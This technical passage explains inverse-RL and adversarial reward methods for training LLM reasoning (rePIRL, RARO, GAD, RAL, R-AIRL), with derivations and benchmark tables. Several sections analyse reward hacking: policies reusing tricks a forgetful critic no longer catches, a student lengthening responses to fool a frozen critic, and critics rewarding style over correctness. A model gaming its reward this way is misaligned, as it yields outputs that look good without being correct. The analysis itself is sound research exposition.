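For the pen problem, suppose an early reward model gives 1 point to any solution with two equations and 0 to the terse one. The expert and the policy write each of the three traces as often as before.

| Trace | Reward | Policy | Weight | Share of total weight | Expert | Expert minus share |
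|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.3 | 9.06 | 0.42 | 0.7 | +0.28 |
| Terse | 0 | 0.2 | 5.00 | 0.16 | 0.2 | +0.04 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 5.44 | 0.42 | 0.1 | −0.32 |

The shares are calculated for ten samples in the policy's exact proportions, with three full traces, two terse and five wrong. These shares equal the probabilities under $p_\phi$, even though none of the samples came from $p_\phi$. The last column gives the direction of the update, which raises the reward of the full trace and lowers the reward of the wrong one.

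Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) developed this procedure in *Guided Cost Learning* for robot tasks such as placing a dish gently in a rack. Earlier methods drew their samples from a fixed distribution, but Finn and colleagues also trained the sampler, alternating reward updates with reinforcement learning steps that move the policy towards higher reward under the current model. The ideal sampler is $p_\phi$ itself, because every weight then equals $Z_\phi$ and all samples count equally.

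They also found two ways for the procedure to fail. Without the weights, the estimate is wrong however many samples there are. With small batches, the objective often grew without limit unless the demonstrations were added to the samples used to estimate $Z_\phi$. A demonstration that the policy did not sample is missing from that estimate, so raising its reward improves the first term of the objective without worsening the second. This matters for text, where a policy almost never reproduces a demonstration word for word.

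### Why long traces make the weights unstable

A trace's weight is a product of one factor per token, so small differences compound. If the log-weights of two sampled 500-token traces differ by an average of 0.02 per token, their totals differ by 10, and one trace counts about 22,000 times as much as the other. The estimate then depends almost entirely on one trace, and a different batch would give a different estimate.

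More samples would help, but an accurate estimate would need far too many. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions it takes about $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. A divergence of 0.02 per token over 500 tokens again gives $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 samples per problem. Wu and colleagues sample four per problem and allow responses of up to 3,000 tokens.

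The first of their two adjustments is to compute the normalised weights in log space, as a softmax over $R_\phi(x,y_j) - \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$. This prevents numerical overflow, since the probability of a long trace is too small for a computer to store directly, but it doesn't make the weights any more even.

The second adjustment averages a trace's token rewards in the loss instead of summing them, which stops long traces from dominating the update. This departs from the derivation, where the total reward determines a trace's probability. The printed algorithm still computes each weight from the total reward and the probability of the whole trace, so averaging the loss does not remove the imbalance between weights.

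Policy-training algorithms that reweight whole responses by the ratio of new to old probability have the same problem. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, because otherwise a few tokens can dramatically change the ratio of a whole response. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this lowers the variance but introduces bias. According to *VESPO* (2026), the bias arises because two responses with the same average log-ratio per token get the same weight whatever their lengths. If that average is 0.02, the exact weight is 2.7 for a response of 50 tokens and 22,000 for one of 500, but the geometric mean is 1.02 for both. Averaging inside rePIRL's weights would introduce the same bias.

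### The training loop

For each batch of problems, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes four traces per problem, and the program retrieves the expert's traces for the same problems.
2. An answer check gives each trace an outcome reward of 1 or 0.
3. Policy traces with correct answers join the expert traces. Failed traces remain as policy traces and receive importance weights.
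4. An update to the reward model raises the average reward of the first group and lowers the weighted average of the second.
5. The reward model scores the policy's traces, and RLOO updates the policy.

Wu and colleagues added the sorting in step 3 because training was unstable in their preliminary experiments, as adversarial training often is. Sorting requires answer labels as well as demonstrations. In the maximum-entropy gradient, the upward and downward pushes on a trace balance when $p_\phi$ matches the expert. With sorting they never balance, because updates only raise the reward of correct policy traces and only lower the reward of failed ones. The gap between the two rewards can therefore keep growing, as in the failure that Finn and colleagues described. In practice, a very low learning rate for the reward model ($3 \times 10^{-8}$, compared with $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy),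 gradient clipping and training for only two epochs limit this growth.

In the main experiments, the policy's reward is the outcome reward plus the process reward multiplied by 0.05 (for Qwen2.5-3B) or 0.1 (for Qwen3-4B). With the smaller multiplier, a failed trace needs a process reward 20 points higher than a correct trace's to earn the same total reward. How much the process reward contributes therefore depends on the scale of the learned reward as well as the multiplier. When all four attempts fail, the outcome rewards are equal and only the process rewards distinguish the traces.

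The mixture also weakens the argument for sampling from the policy. Wu and colleagues expect the weights to approach 1 as training proceeds, which requires the policy to move towards $p_\phi$. But $p_\phi$ is the best policy for the learned reward alone, with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The experiments use an entropy weight of 0.001 and add an answer check, so training moves the policy towards a different optimum and the weights need not approach 1.

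### Results with an answer check

Wu and colleagues sampled 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems from PRIME's training data and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write four solutions to each. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on the mathematics problems first, then trained the resulting models on the coding problems. The table gives average pass@1 with greedy decoding on five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

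| Method | 3B, mathematics | 3B, coding | 4B, mathematics | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.4% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| SFT on Claude's traces | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| SFT, then outcome reward | 25.7% | 21.6% | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| Process reward from rollout labels | 30.7% | 25.7% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| PRIME | 29.9% | 25.2% | 39.3% | 31.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
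| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

rePIRL has the highest average in every column. SFT made both models worse than they were at the start, so copying Claude's traces was not a useful way to exploit them here, at least with these settings. The rollout-label baseline used the existing reward model from Math-Shepherd, whose training problems were all mathematical, which makes it a weak comparison for coding.

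The most informative baseline is the outcome reward alone, because it shows what the process reward adds. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the gain is 1.8 points in the table but 2.8 in the text. The larger figure matches another table, where the baseline's five scores average 30.7%. When the models sampled their answers instead of taking the most probable tokens, the gain was only 0.7 points.

Most of the 1.8-point gap comes from AIME 2024, a benchmark with only 30 problems. rePIRL solved three of them (10.0%) and the outcome-only model solved one (3.3%). The base model had also solved three, so rePIRL matched its score while the outcome-only model solved two fewer. Without AIME, rePIRL averages 39.4% and the outcome-only model 38.9%.

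The evidence for Qwen3-4B is better. The model's gain of 3.2 points in mathematics falls only to 2.5 without AIME. Its AIME score of 16.0% does not correspond to a whole number of the 30 problems, so it must be an average over runs or an error. In coding, the gains of 3.6 and 4.3 points come mainly from LeetCode, where each model improved by 6.1 points over outcome-only training. On LiveCodeBench, the other coding benchmark, the gains were 0.9 and 2.6 points, and for each model at least one baseline scored slightly higher than rePIRL.

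In an ablation, Wu and colleagues stopped counting correct policy traces as expert traces. Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics average fell to 31.7%, the same as the outcome reward achieved without a reward model. In that setting, the learned reward gave no measurable gain unless its training also used answer labels.

Using a smaller reward model also lowered the average. Replacing the 3B reward model with a 1.5B one reduced it to 31.8%, and replacing the 4B one with a 1.7B one reduced it to 38.7%. Wu and colleagues note that both results still beat outcome-only training, but the margins are 0.1 and 0.3 points. The reward model may therefore need to be as large as the policy, which adds to the compute required for training.

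Other choices made less difference. Traces from the open model DeepSeek-R1 worked about as well as Claude's. rePIRL also improved results under PPO and GRPO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms, though only slightly under PPO. Wu and colleagues found that the importance weights did better on all the mathematics benchmarks than a simpler scheme that updates the policy more often between reward updates. This suggests that the weights help despite their instability, perhaps by concentrating the update on failed traces that score too high.

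On the 3B mathematics task, rePIRL took about 13.3 hours to train on eight GPUs, compared with 14.6 for PRIME. These times don't account for the 28,000 expert solutions that rePIRL needs in each domain and PRIME does not.

### Training on the learned reward alone

Other experiments dropped the outcome reward from the policy's objective. Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, still rose from 46.0% to 59.6%, compared with 63.6% when it was trained with the outcome reward alone. The learned reward alone thus produced most of the gain that the outcome reward did. But if these experiments still sorted the traces, answer labels influenced the policy indirectly through the reward model.

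Reusing a finished reward model tests more directly whether IRL has produced a reward that works beyond its own training run, which GAIL's critic cannot do. Wu and colleagues froze the reward model they had trained with Qwen3-4B and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the MATH dataset. The policy received only the learned reward and a small reward for correct formatting, with no outcome reward. Its results on three benchmarks were comparable to those of a policy trained with an answer check.

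This is the strongest result in the paper, because the frozen reward could not adapt to the new policy's mistakes. The transfer was still fairly easy. The new policy started from the same base model as the old one, so it probably made similar mistakes, and the reward model's training data already included competition mathematics. A policy from another model family, or problems from another subject, would better test how far the reward generalizes.

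Wu and colleagues then trained only on the MATH problems that Qwen3-4B-Base could not solve. With an outcome reward, accuracy barely changed for a long time, as expected when nearly every attempt fails. With the process reward, accuracy rose early and ended higher. The learned reward is useful here because it can rank four failed attempts by how promising they look. The ranking must have been at least partly right for accuracy to improve.

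### Whether other methods are special cases

Wu and colleagues also claim that rePIRL unifies earlier methods, presenting each as rePIRL with extra assumptions, but their proofs establish less than this.

For DPO, rePIRL adds $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the reward, treats a whole response as one action, and proves that the best entropy-regularized policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, the familiar result of training with a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO starts from the same formula, so the two methods share an ideal policy for a given reward. Treating the response as one action is a mild restriction for text, because the token probabilities multiply to give the same result. But the proof takes the reward as given. DPO fits its policy to preference pairs, while rePIRL fits a reward to demonstrations, and the proof doesn't show how to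 convert one kind of data into the other. A similar proof for DQO, which learns Q-values from token-level reward labels, has the same limitation.

The argument about Math-Shepherd relies on a proposition that rePIRL's reward objective is equivalent to the cross-entropy loss of AIRL's critic for whole traces, with $e^{R_\phi(y)}/z$ in place of $e^{f(y)}$. The result comes from Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), who proved it for guided cost learning in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. They showed that the two objectives have equal gradients if the samples that estimate the normalising sum come from an equal mixture of expert and policy traces, and the constant $z$ takes the value that minimizes the critic's loss.

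Wu and colleagues' proof introduces the mixture without comment, although it is meant to cover an objective that samples only from the policy. The equivalence also does not describe their algorithm, which puts only failed policy traces into the weighted average and has no $z$ to fit.

Even where the equivalence holds, it does not extend to Math-Shepherd. Both methods use a cross-entropy loss, as almost every classifier does, but what a classifier learns depends on its labels. The critic's labels record who wrote a whole trace, whereas those in *Math-Shepherd* record whether a completer could get from a particular step to the known answer. If the policy writes "4 × 6 = 24" and then subtracts wrongly, Math-Shepherd labels the multiplication as good, while rePIRL lowers the average reward of the whole trace. Math-Shepherd's essential requirement is the known answer. Wu and colleagues list access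 to the expert policy among its requirements, but the completer was an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics.

For PRIME, the proposition states when a log-ratio can serve as both an outcome and a process reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, which proposed that reward, says its only assumption is the log-ratio form. Wu and colleagues describe PRIME's loss as rePIRL's without the importance weights, but they write it as a difference between averages of $e^{r_\phi}$. That expression is not a cross-entropy loss, and removing the weights from their own objective does not produce it.

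The rePIRL and PRIME algorithms are similar, though. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME also combines process and outcome rewards when it updates the policy. Once rePIRL has sorted the policy's traces by outcome, it differs from PRIME mainly in that it adds expert traces to the correct ones, weights the failures and lets the token reward take any form. PRIME needs no expert traces, so neither method's assumptions are a subset of the other's.

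## Demonstrations that show only the answer

Most expert work includes the result but not the reasoning that led to it. A poet publishes the poem and a programmer submits the corrected code, but neither usually writes down the failed attempts. rePIRL avoids this problem by having Claude write out full solutions, which requires a stronger model that can already do the task. If the demonstration for the pen problem is just "15", SFT can train a policy to answer 15 immediately, but the demonstration contains no reasoning for the policy to copy.

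### Reasoning as a latent variable

Let $z$ be the reasoning and $a$ the final answer, which here means a whole text and not a single token. A reasoning policy writes both, with probability $\pi_\theta(z, a \mid x)$. The demonstration contains only the expert's answer $a^E$, so its likelihood adds up every way in which the policy could have reached it:

$$\pi_\theta(a^E \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z, a^E \mid x).$$

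An unobserved quantity like $z$ is called a latent variable. The sum over $z$, like the normalising sum $Z_\phi$, has far too many terms to compute. Its gradient is no easier to compute, because it is an average over the reasoning the policy would have used, given that it ended at $a^E$. A policy that rarely reaches $a^E$ provides few examples of that reasoning. One shortcut is to give a model the answer, ask it to invent a rationale, and fine-tune on the result.

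### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

The sum is also an average over reasoning that the policy samples for itself:

$$\pi_\theta(a^E \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\pi_\theta(a^E \mid x, z)\big].$$

This suggests a reward that needs no critic. The policy writes its reasoning, a program appends the expert's answer, and the reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Suppose the policy reasons soundly about the pens 30% of the time and then gives 15 a probability of 0.99, and otherwise gives it 0.02. The average reward is 0.31, which is the likelihood in the sum. If 15 is the only acceptable answer, this average is also the policy's accuracy, so the reward has the same average as a verifier's but varies less.

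Using an answer's probability as the reward works poorly for long answers because that probability is a product over tokens. In a 20-token answer, the policy might give every token probability 0.9 except one, where it prefers a synonym and gives the expert's word 0.01. That word cuts the product from 0.12 to 0.001, but the average token probability only from 0.90 to 0.86. *RLPR* (2025) therefore rewards this average, and describes the earlier method as limited to answers of fewer than seven tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead scores the policy's own answer by how probable that answer makes the reference answer.

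According to *DARL* (2026), such methods assume that a capable model can evaluate its own output consistently. They also score reasoning against a single reference answer. If a puzzle has several solutions, reasoning that leads to a correct solution other than the reference may receive little reward. If the reference is a poem, hardly any reasoning will make its exact wording probable.

### A reward that depends only on the answer

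Cai and colleagues avoid the sum by learning a reward $r_\phi(x, a)$ for question-answer pairs. They presented their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), at ICML 2026.

Suppose a policy maximizes this reward with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model. The best policy writes each combination of reasoning and answer with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z, a \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,a)/\beta}$. The reward does not depend on $z$, so it comes outside the sum:

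$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,a)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)} \sum_z \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z, a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,a)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)}.$$

Fitting the reward means maximizing $\log \pi^*(a^E \mid x)$. The term $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^E \mid x)$ still hides a sum over reasoning, but it does not depend on $\phi$ and drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi L = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_E}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,a')\big]\Big).$$

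This is the maximum-entropy gradient with answers in place of traces. Estimating the second average requires only sampled answers, so the policy's reasoning can be discarded after it produces each answer. RARO samples from the current policy instead of $\pi^*$, an approximation that gets worse if the reward changes faster than the policy can adapt.

The reward comes from a critic, a language model that reads a question and an answer, reasons in writing, and then labels the answer as the expert's or the policy's. The reward is the probability $p$ that the critic chooses the label "expert". The gradient of $p$ is $p\,\nabla_\phi \log p$. Since the critic chooses "expert" with probability $p$, this is the average reinforcement learning update when the critic receives 1 point for that label and 0 for the other. For the policy's answers, the minus sign in $\nabla_\phi L$ is equivalent to giving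 the point for the label "policy" instead. The critic can therefore also learn by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for each correct label, and GRPO can train both models.

### Why the critic compares two answers

A critic with this reward does best by labelling an answer "expert" whenever the expert writes it more often than the policy does, by any margin. It therefore learns less than GAIL's critic, which estimates the density ratio. Once the expert and the policy write every answer equally often, either label is right half the time, so training no longer favours one label and the policy's reward becomes random. Cai and colleagues observed high-variance rewards and unstable training with a critic of this kind.

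The signal weakens well before that point. Suppose the expert always answers 15 and the policy does so 90% of the time. The ideal critic labels 15 as the expert's and every other number as the policy's, which makes it a perfect verifier. On an equal mixture of expert and policy answers, it is right only 55% of the time, because it mislabels all of the policy's correct answers. A critic that labelled everything "expert" would be right 50% of the time, so being able to do the arithmetic raises a critic's accuracy by only five points.

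RARO's critic therefore receives both answers to the same question and names the expert's, or declares a tie. The rewards are as follows.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

These tie values are for mathematics; for poetry, the critic's tie value was 0.5. A critic that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average by choosing, so with the mathematics values it should declare a tie whenever $p$ is below 0.55. If both answers are 15, no critic can average more than 0.5 by choosing, so it should declare a tie. The policy then always receives 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random.

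### One round with numbers

The four traces for the pen problem from the beginning give the answers 15, 13, 15 and 1. Suppose the expert's answer is 15, but the critic makes the same subtraction error as trace B and prefers 13. RARO subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.55, from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Trace | Answer | Verdict | Policy's reward | Advantage |
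|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | Tie | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| B | 13 | Policy | 1 | +0.45 |
| C | 15 | Tie | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| D | 1 | Expert | 0 | −0.55 |

This round reinforces the wrong answer most, so the correction has to come from the critic's training. Suppose the critic judges the pair of 15 and 13 four more times, picking 15 twice, picking 13 once and declaring a tie once. Its rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.55, so the advantages are +0.36, +0.36, −0.64 and −0.09, and the update favours the reasoning that led the critic to pick 15. Once the critic reliably rejects 13, the policy's rewards become 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0, and the advantages are +0.3 for both traces that end in 15 and −0.3 for the others.

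With these values, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct one whenever the critic picks it more than 60% of the time. The scheme works only if the critic learns to detect the policy's mistakes faster than the policy learns to exploit errors in the critic's judgments.

The critic can fall behind by forgetting the policy's earlier tricks. Without a safeguard, the policy cycled through a fixed set of them, reusing old ones once the critic no longer recognised them. RARO therefore draws half of the critic's training pairs from a replay buffer of all past policy answers, while the policy learns only from fresh samples.

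A single language model serves as both policy and critic, with different prompts, and one update trains both. This saves memory, but whatever the critic learns can also improve the policy directly. That matters for the mathematics results, because telling the expert's answer from a different one amounts to solving the problem with two options given. In one printed example, the critic works out a double integral from scratch, gets $\pi$, and picks the matching answer. On these problems, the critic's share of the loss was eight times the policy's, so part of the training was close to reinforcement learning on multiple-choice mathematics.

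### Countdown, mathematics and poetry

Cai and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 2,048 tokens for reasoning. For Countdown, in which the model combines four integers to make 24, GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. For DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, the demonstrations were only the final answers. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems, and the original poem was the demonstration. The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original.

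| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry wins, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 40.7% | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT with invented rationales | 12.5% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 33.0% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reference-answer probability | 2.2% | 37.7% | 43.1% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
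| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifier | 57.7% | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% | – |

RARO beats the best alternative without a verifier by 13.7 points on Countdown. With the 7B model, it does so by 8.2 points on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. On Countdown, it achieves 94% of the improvement over the base model that training with a verifier does, but only 55% to 60% on DeepMath. A critic can easily check whether an expression equals 24, but it often has to solve a DeepMath problem to check the answer.

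The lead on DeepMath grows with model size. At 1.5B it is 3.6 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.9, so that result alone would not be convincing. The standard errors cover only the choice of test problems, not the variation between training runs. DeepMath is also a limited test because its demonstrations are the same answers that the verifier uses, so RARO has the same information and lacks only the checking program.

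Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage. Most Countdown puzzles presumably have several solutions, so a reward for reproducing one particular solution is a poor fit. Cai and colleagues tried two versions of that reward and reported the better one. One version set a floor on the reward by counting any answer log-probability below −10 as −10. A 100-token poem whose tokens average a probability of 0.3 has a log-probability of −120, so every poem would get the same reward and the policy would learn nothing. The other version used the average log-probability per token and had no floor.

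The poetry results depend heavily on GPT-5, which both wrote the prompts and judged the poems. The 25% win rate against published poets may reflect GPT-5's preferences more than the quality of the poems, although the comparison between methods is fairer because GPT-5 judged them all. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 65.4 with SFT to 77.3 with RARO. Training was less stable than on mathematics, and rewards oscillated throughout.

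On Countdown, RARO's accuracy rose with the reasoning budget, from 33.1% at 256 tokens to 54.4% at 2,048. SFT stayed at 40.7%, so it was better than RARO at the smallest budget. The policy trained with 2,048 tokens reached 61.3% when it was allowed 4,096 at test time. The larger 3B model did worse, at 49.7%, but so did training with a verifier at that size. On DeepMath, using the critic to choose among 16 attempts raised the 7B model's accuracy to 68.4%.

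Each RARO step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps because the critic had to learn as well.

### Which parts matter

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 1.5B DeepMath run.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
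| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Sharing weights between the policy and the critic made no difference beyond sampling error, and neither did allowing ties. The policy gained about as much when the critic was a separate model, which suggests that its gains do not come mainly from the critic's practice at multiple-choice mathematics. Without its reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time, so the policy received the same reward whatever it wrote.

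In the full version, the critic ended up calling about 70% of pairs ties. The policy answered 41% of test problems correctly, so unless the training problems were much easier, many ties must have involved a wrong answer. The tie reward encourages this when a small critic cannot solve the problem, and the policy then receives no penalty for its mistake.

### Telling a student from its teacher

A critic can also compare the responses of a small student model with those of a stronger teacher model. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the training signal must come from the teacher's text alone, without its token probabilities, and must apply to whatever the student currently writes. Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2025) meet both requirements with generative adversarial distillation (GAD) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

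GAD's critic is a copy of the student with an extra layer that scores each response without reasoning. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, with the teacher's response always counted as the winner. Responses are compared with the teacher's only in this loss. When GRPO trains the student, the critic scores each response separately, so no rule is needed for ties between two good responses.

With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and 200,000 chat prompts, GAD raised a 14B student's score in GPT-4o's ratings from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for SFT on the same responses and 51.7 for the teacher. The student outscored the teacher it was trained to imitate, possibly because GPT-4o favored longer responses. GAD's responses averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's ratings to choose which checkpoint to report.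 Human annotators preferred GAD in most comparisons, which supports the direction of the result. But the prompts were general chat, so the results show little about reasoning.

When GAD's critic was frozen, the student learned after about 300 steps to write responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. A critic that kept learning prevented this for thousands of steps. GAD also needed a warm-up that first brought the student closer to the teacher, because otherwise the critic could tell the two apart too easily. A later paper, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), keeps old student responses to train the critic, much like RARO's replay buffer.

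### A larger judge

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether a critic's reward can teach correctness without a verifier. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a critic's output by a verifier's. Trained without the verifier, a 7B model learned to make small, human-looking bug fixes but did not become more accurate. The critic's reward alone also brought no meaningful gain on a coding version of Countdown.

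Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, report the opposite. Their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), uses a separate judge that receives one answer at a time and outputs a single token, without reasoning. Apart from a format check, the policy's only reward is the probability the judge gives to the token for "reference". To keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy, the program skips most of the judge's updates while the judge's accuracy is above a threshold. The tasks in the table are four-digit multiplication, the coding version of Countdown, and finding a molecule's formula from a text code for its structure.

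| Method | Multiplication | Countdown code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Verifier | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Judge times verifier | 92.5% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1% (0.6B) | 71.8% (1.7B) | 77.3% (8B) |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 87.8% (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

RAL with the larger judge matches the verifier on the first two tasks. Its small leads are within the margins of error, and it trained for longer. On molecules it clearly beats the verifier, perhaps because the judge can rank wrong answers that a verifier would all score zero. But plain SFT on the answers does better than either, so there was little reason to use reinforcement learning on that task.

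In multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell almost to chance, but its scores still reflected how close an answer was to the correct one. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a perfect verifier labels only 55% of answers correctly. A single-answer critic can therefore still be useful near the end of training if each question has one right answer.

The size of the judge probably explains much of the disagreement. Damani and colleagues' critic started as a copy of the policy and did not reason. RARO failed without a reasoning critic, and on Countdown code RAL's smaller judges stalled or got worse. A reward can favour correct answers only if the critic can recognise them, either by reasoning or because it is a stronger model. If it is a stronger model, some of the signal may come from its earlier training. Using the same large judge without training it on the reference answers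 would test this, but Bou and colleagues did not do so on the three exact tasks. A larger critic does not always help, and GAD worked slightly worse when the critic was larger than the student.

They also trained a 32B model to write abstracts for grant proposals from the title alone, with a 235B judge. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side took the generated one for the real one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training. Abstracts from later in training cite preliminary findings, as real ones do, but the model must have invented them because it had only the title.

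### No judgment of the steps

All these critics ignore the reasoning, and the derivation of RARO shows what follows from that. Since the reward multiplies every trace with the same answer by the same factor, training in the ideal case leaves the proportions among those traces as they were:

$$\pi^*(z \mid x, a) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, a).$$

Suppose the reference model reaches 15 by sound reasoning 27% of the time, reaches it through two errors that cancel out 3% of the time, and otherwise gets a wrong answer. With a reward of 1 for answering 15 and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy produces these three outcomes 68%, 8% and 24% of the time. Correct answers rise from 30% to 76%, but one in ten of them still relies on false equations.

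Sound methods may become more common because they solve more problems, but errors that don't change the final answer can persist. In one of RARO's printed Countdown solutions, the policy finds $48 / (19 - (11 + 6)) = 24$ on its twentieth attempt, after describing 50 as too low and trying the same failed expression three times. The critic receives only the final expression, so this trace gets the same reward as a faultless one.

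## Whether the learned reward tracks correctness or the expert's style

A critic trained to tell expert text from policy text can use any difference between the two. Some differences are errors, and others are in length, layout and favourite phrases. The latter are easier to detect because they run through the whole trace, while an arithmetic slip may affect a single token. A critic that relies on them takes the source shortcut, scoring a trace by who wrote it rather than by whether it is sound. A policy trained on those scores learns to imitate the expert's style without becoming more accurate.

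### Why even a perfect critic rewards style

Better training of the critic does not remove the problem. The ideal critic's log-odds equal the log of the density ratio, which reflects everything that distinguishes the two sources. Suppose that correctness $c$ and layout $s$ are independent for both writers. The log-odds then split into two terms:

$$\log\frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi(y)} = \log\frac{P_E(c)}{P_\pi(c)} + \log\frac{P_E(s)}{P_\pi(s)}.$$

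Let the expert be right 95% of the time and the policy 60%. The expert puts each equation on its own line in 90% of traces, and the policy does so in 5%. The ideal critic gives these rewards:

| | Expert's layout | Policy's usual layout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +3.35 | −1.79 |
| Wrong | +0.81 | −4.33 |

A wrong trace in the expert's layout scores 2.6 points more than a correct one in the policy's own layout. Real text contains many stylistic habits like layout, and their effects on the score add up. An average difference of 0.02 per token comes to 10 points over 500 tokens, while correctness adds 2.5 points in this example.

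However, once the policy uses the expert's layout 90% of the time, the layout term is zero and only correctness affects the reward. A policy can probably copy a layout quickly, after which the critic can only use other differences to tell its traces from the expert's. GRPO also compares traces only with others from the same policy. At the start, about two thirds of groups of eight would contain no trace in the expert's layout, so the layout term would be the same for all eight and would cancel.

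But this reply holds only if the policy comes to match all of the expert's habits and the critic keeps learning as it does. A small model may never write just like a person, and the critic can then keep using style to tell the model's reasoning from the expert's. A critic saved for later use also keeps whatever cues it relied on when training stopped.

### Answer agreement and corrupted traces

Fanconi and colleagues expected this problem and changed the labels. The critic in their method, R-AIRL, gives each token a probability of belonging to a good trace, and the log-odds are the reward. They label expert traces as good, along with policy traces whose final answer matches the expert's. They label all other policy traces as bad, along with corrupted copies of expert traces.

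For arithmetic, a program makes the corruptions by flipping an operator, changing a number, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. In the pen problem, it might produce "24 + 9 = 15" or "Answer: 24". For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT-5.2 writes a plausible argument for each wrong option.

An example with one expert trace and eight policy traces, four of which reach the expert's answer, shows what the new labels change. The table gives the number of labels that each of two simple critics would get right.

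| Training labels | Critic that looks only at the source | Critic that looks only at the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Answer agreement | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Answer agreement plus one corrupted trace | 5 of 10 | 9 or 10 of 10 |

With the original labels, the reward model does better by recognising the author than by checking the answer. Labelling traces by answer agreement reverses this. The corrupted trace removes the remaining benefit of recognising the expert, because expert text then appears in both the positive and negative examples.

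The corrupted trace can also teach the critic to examine the steps. If the corruption changes a step but not the final answer, a critic that scores finished traces by their answers alone gets nine labels right instead of ten. ChatGPT-5.2's corruptions don't help in this way because they always end in a wrong option. They may also create a new shortcut, since the critic can learn that text in ChatGPT-5.2's style is bad. The prompt includes an instruction to match the formatting of the original reasoning, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

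### The ablation

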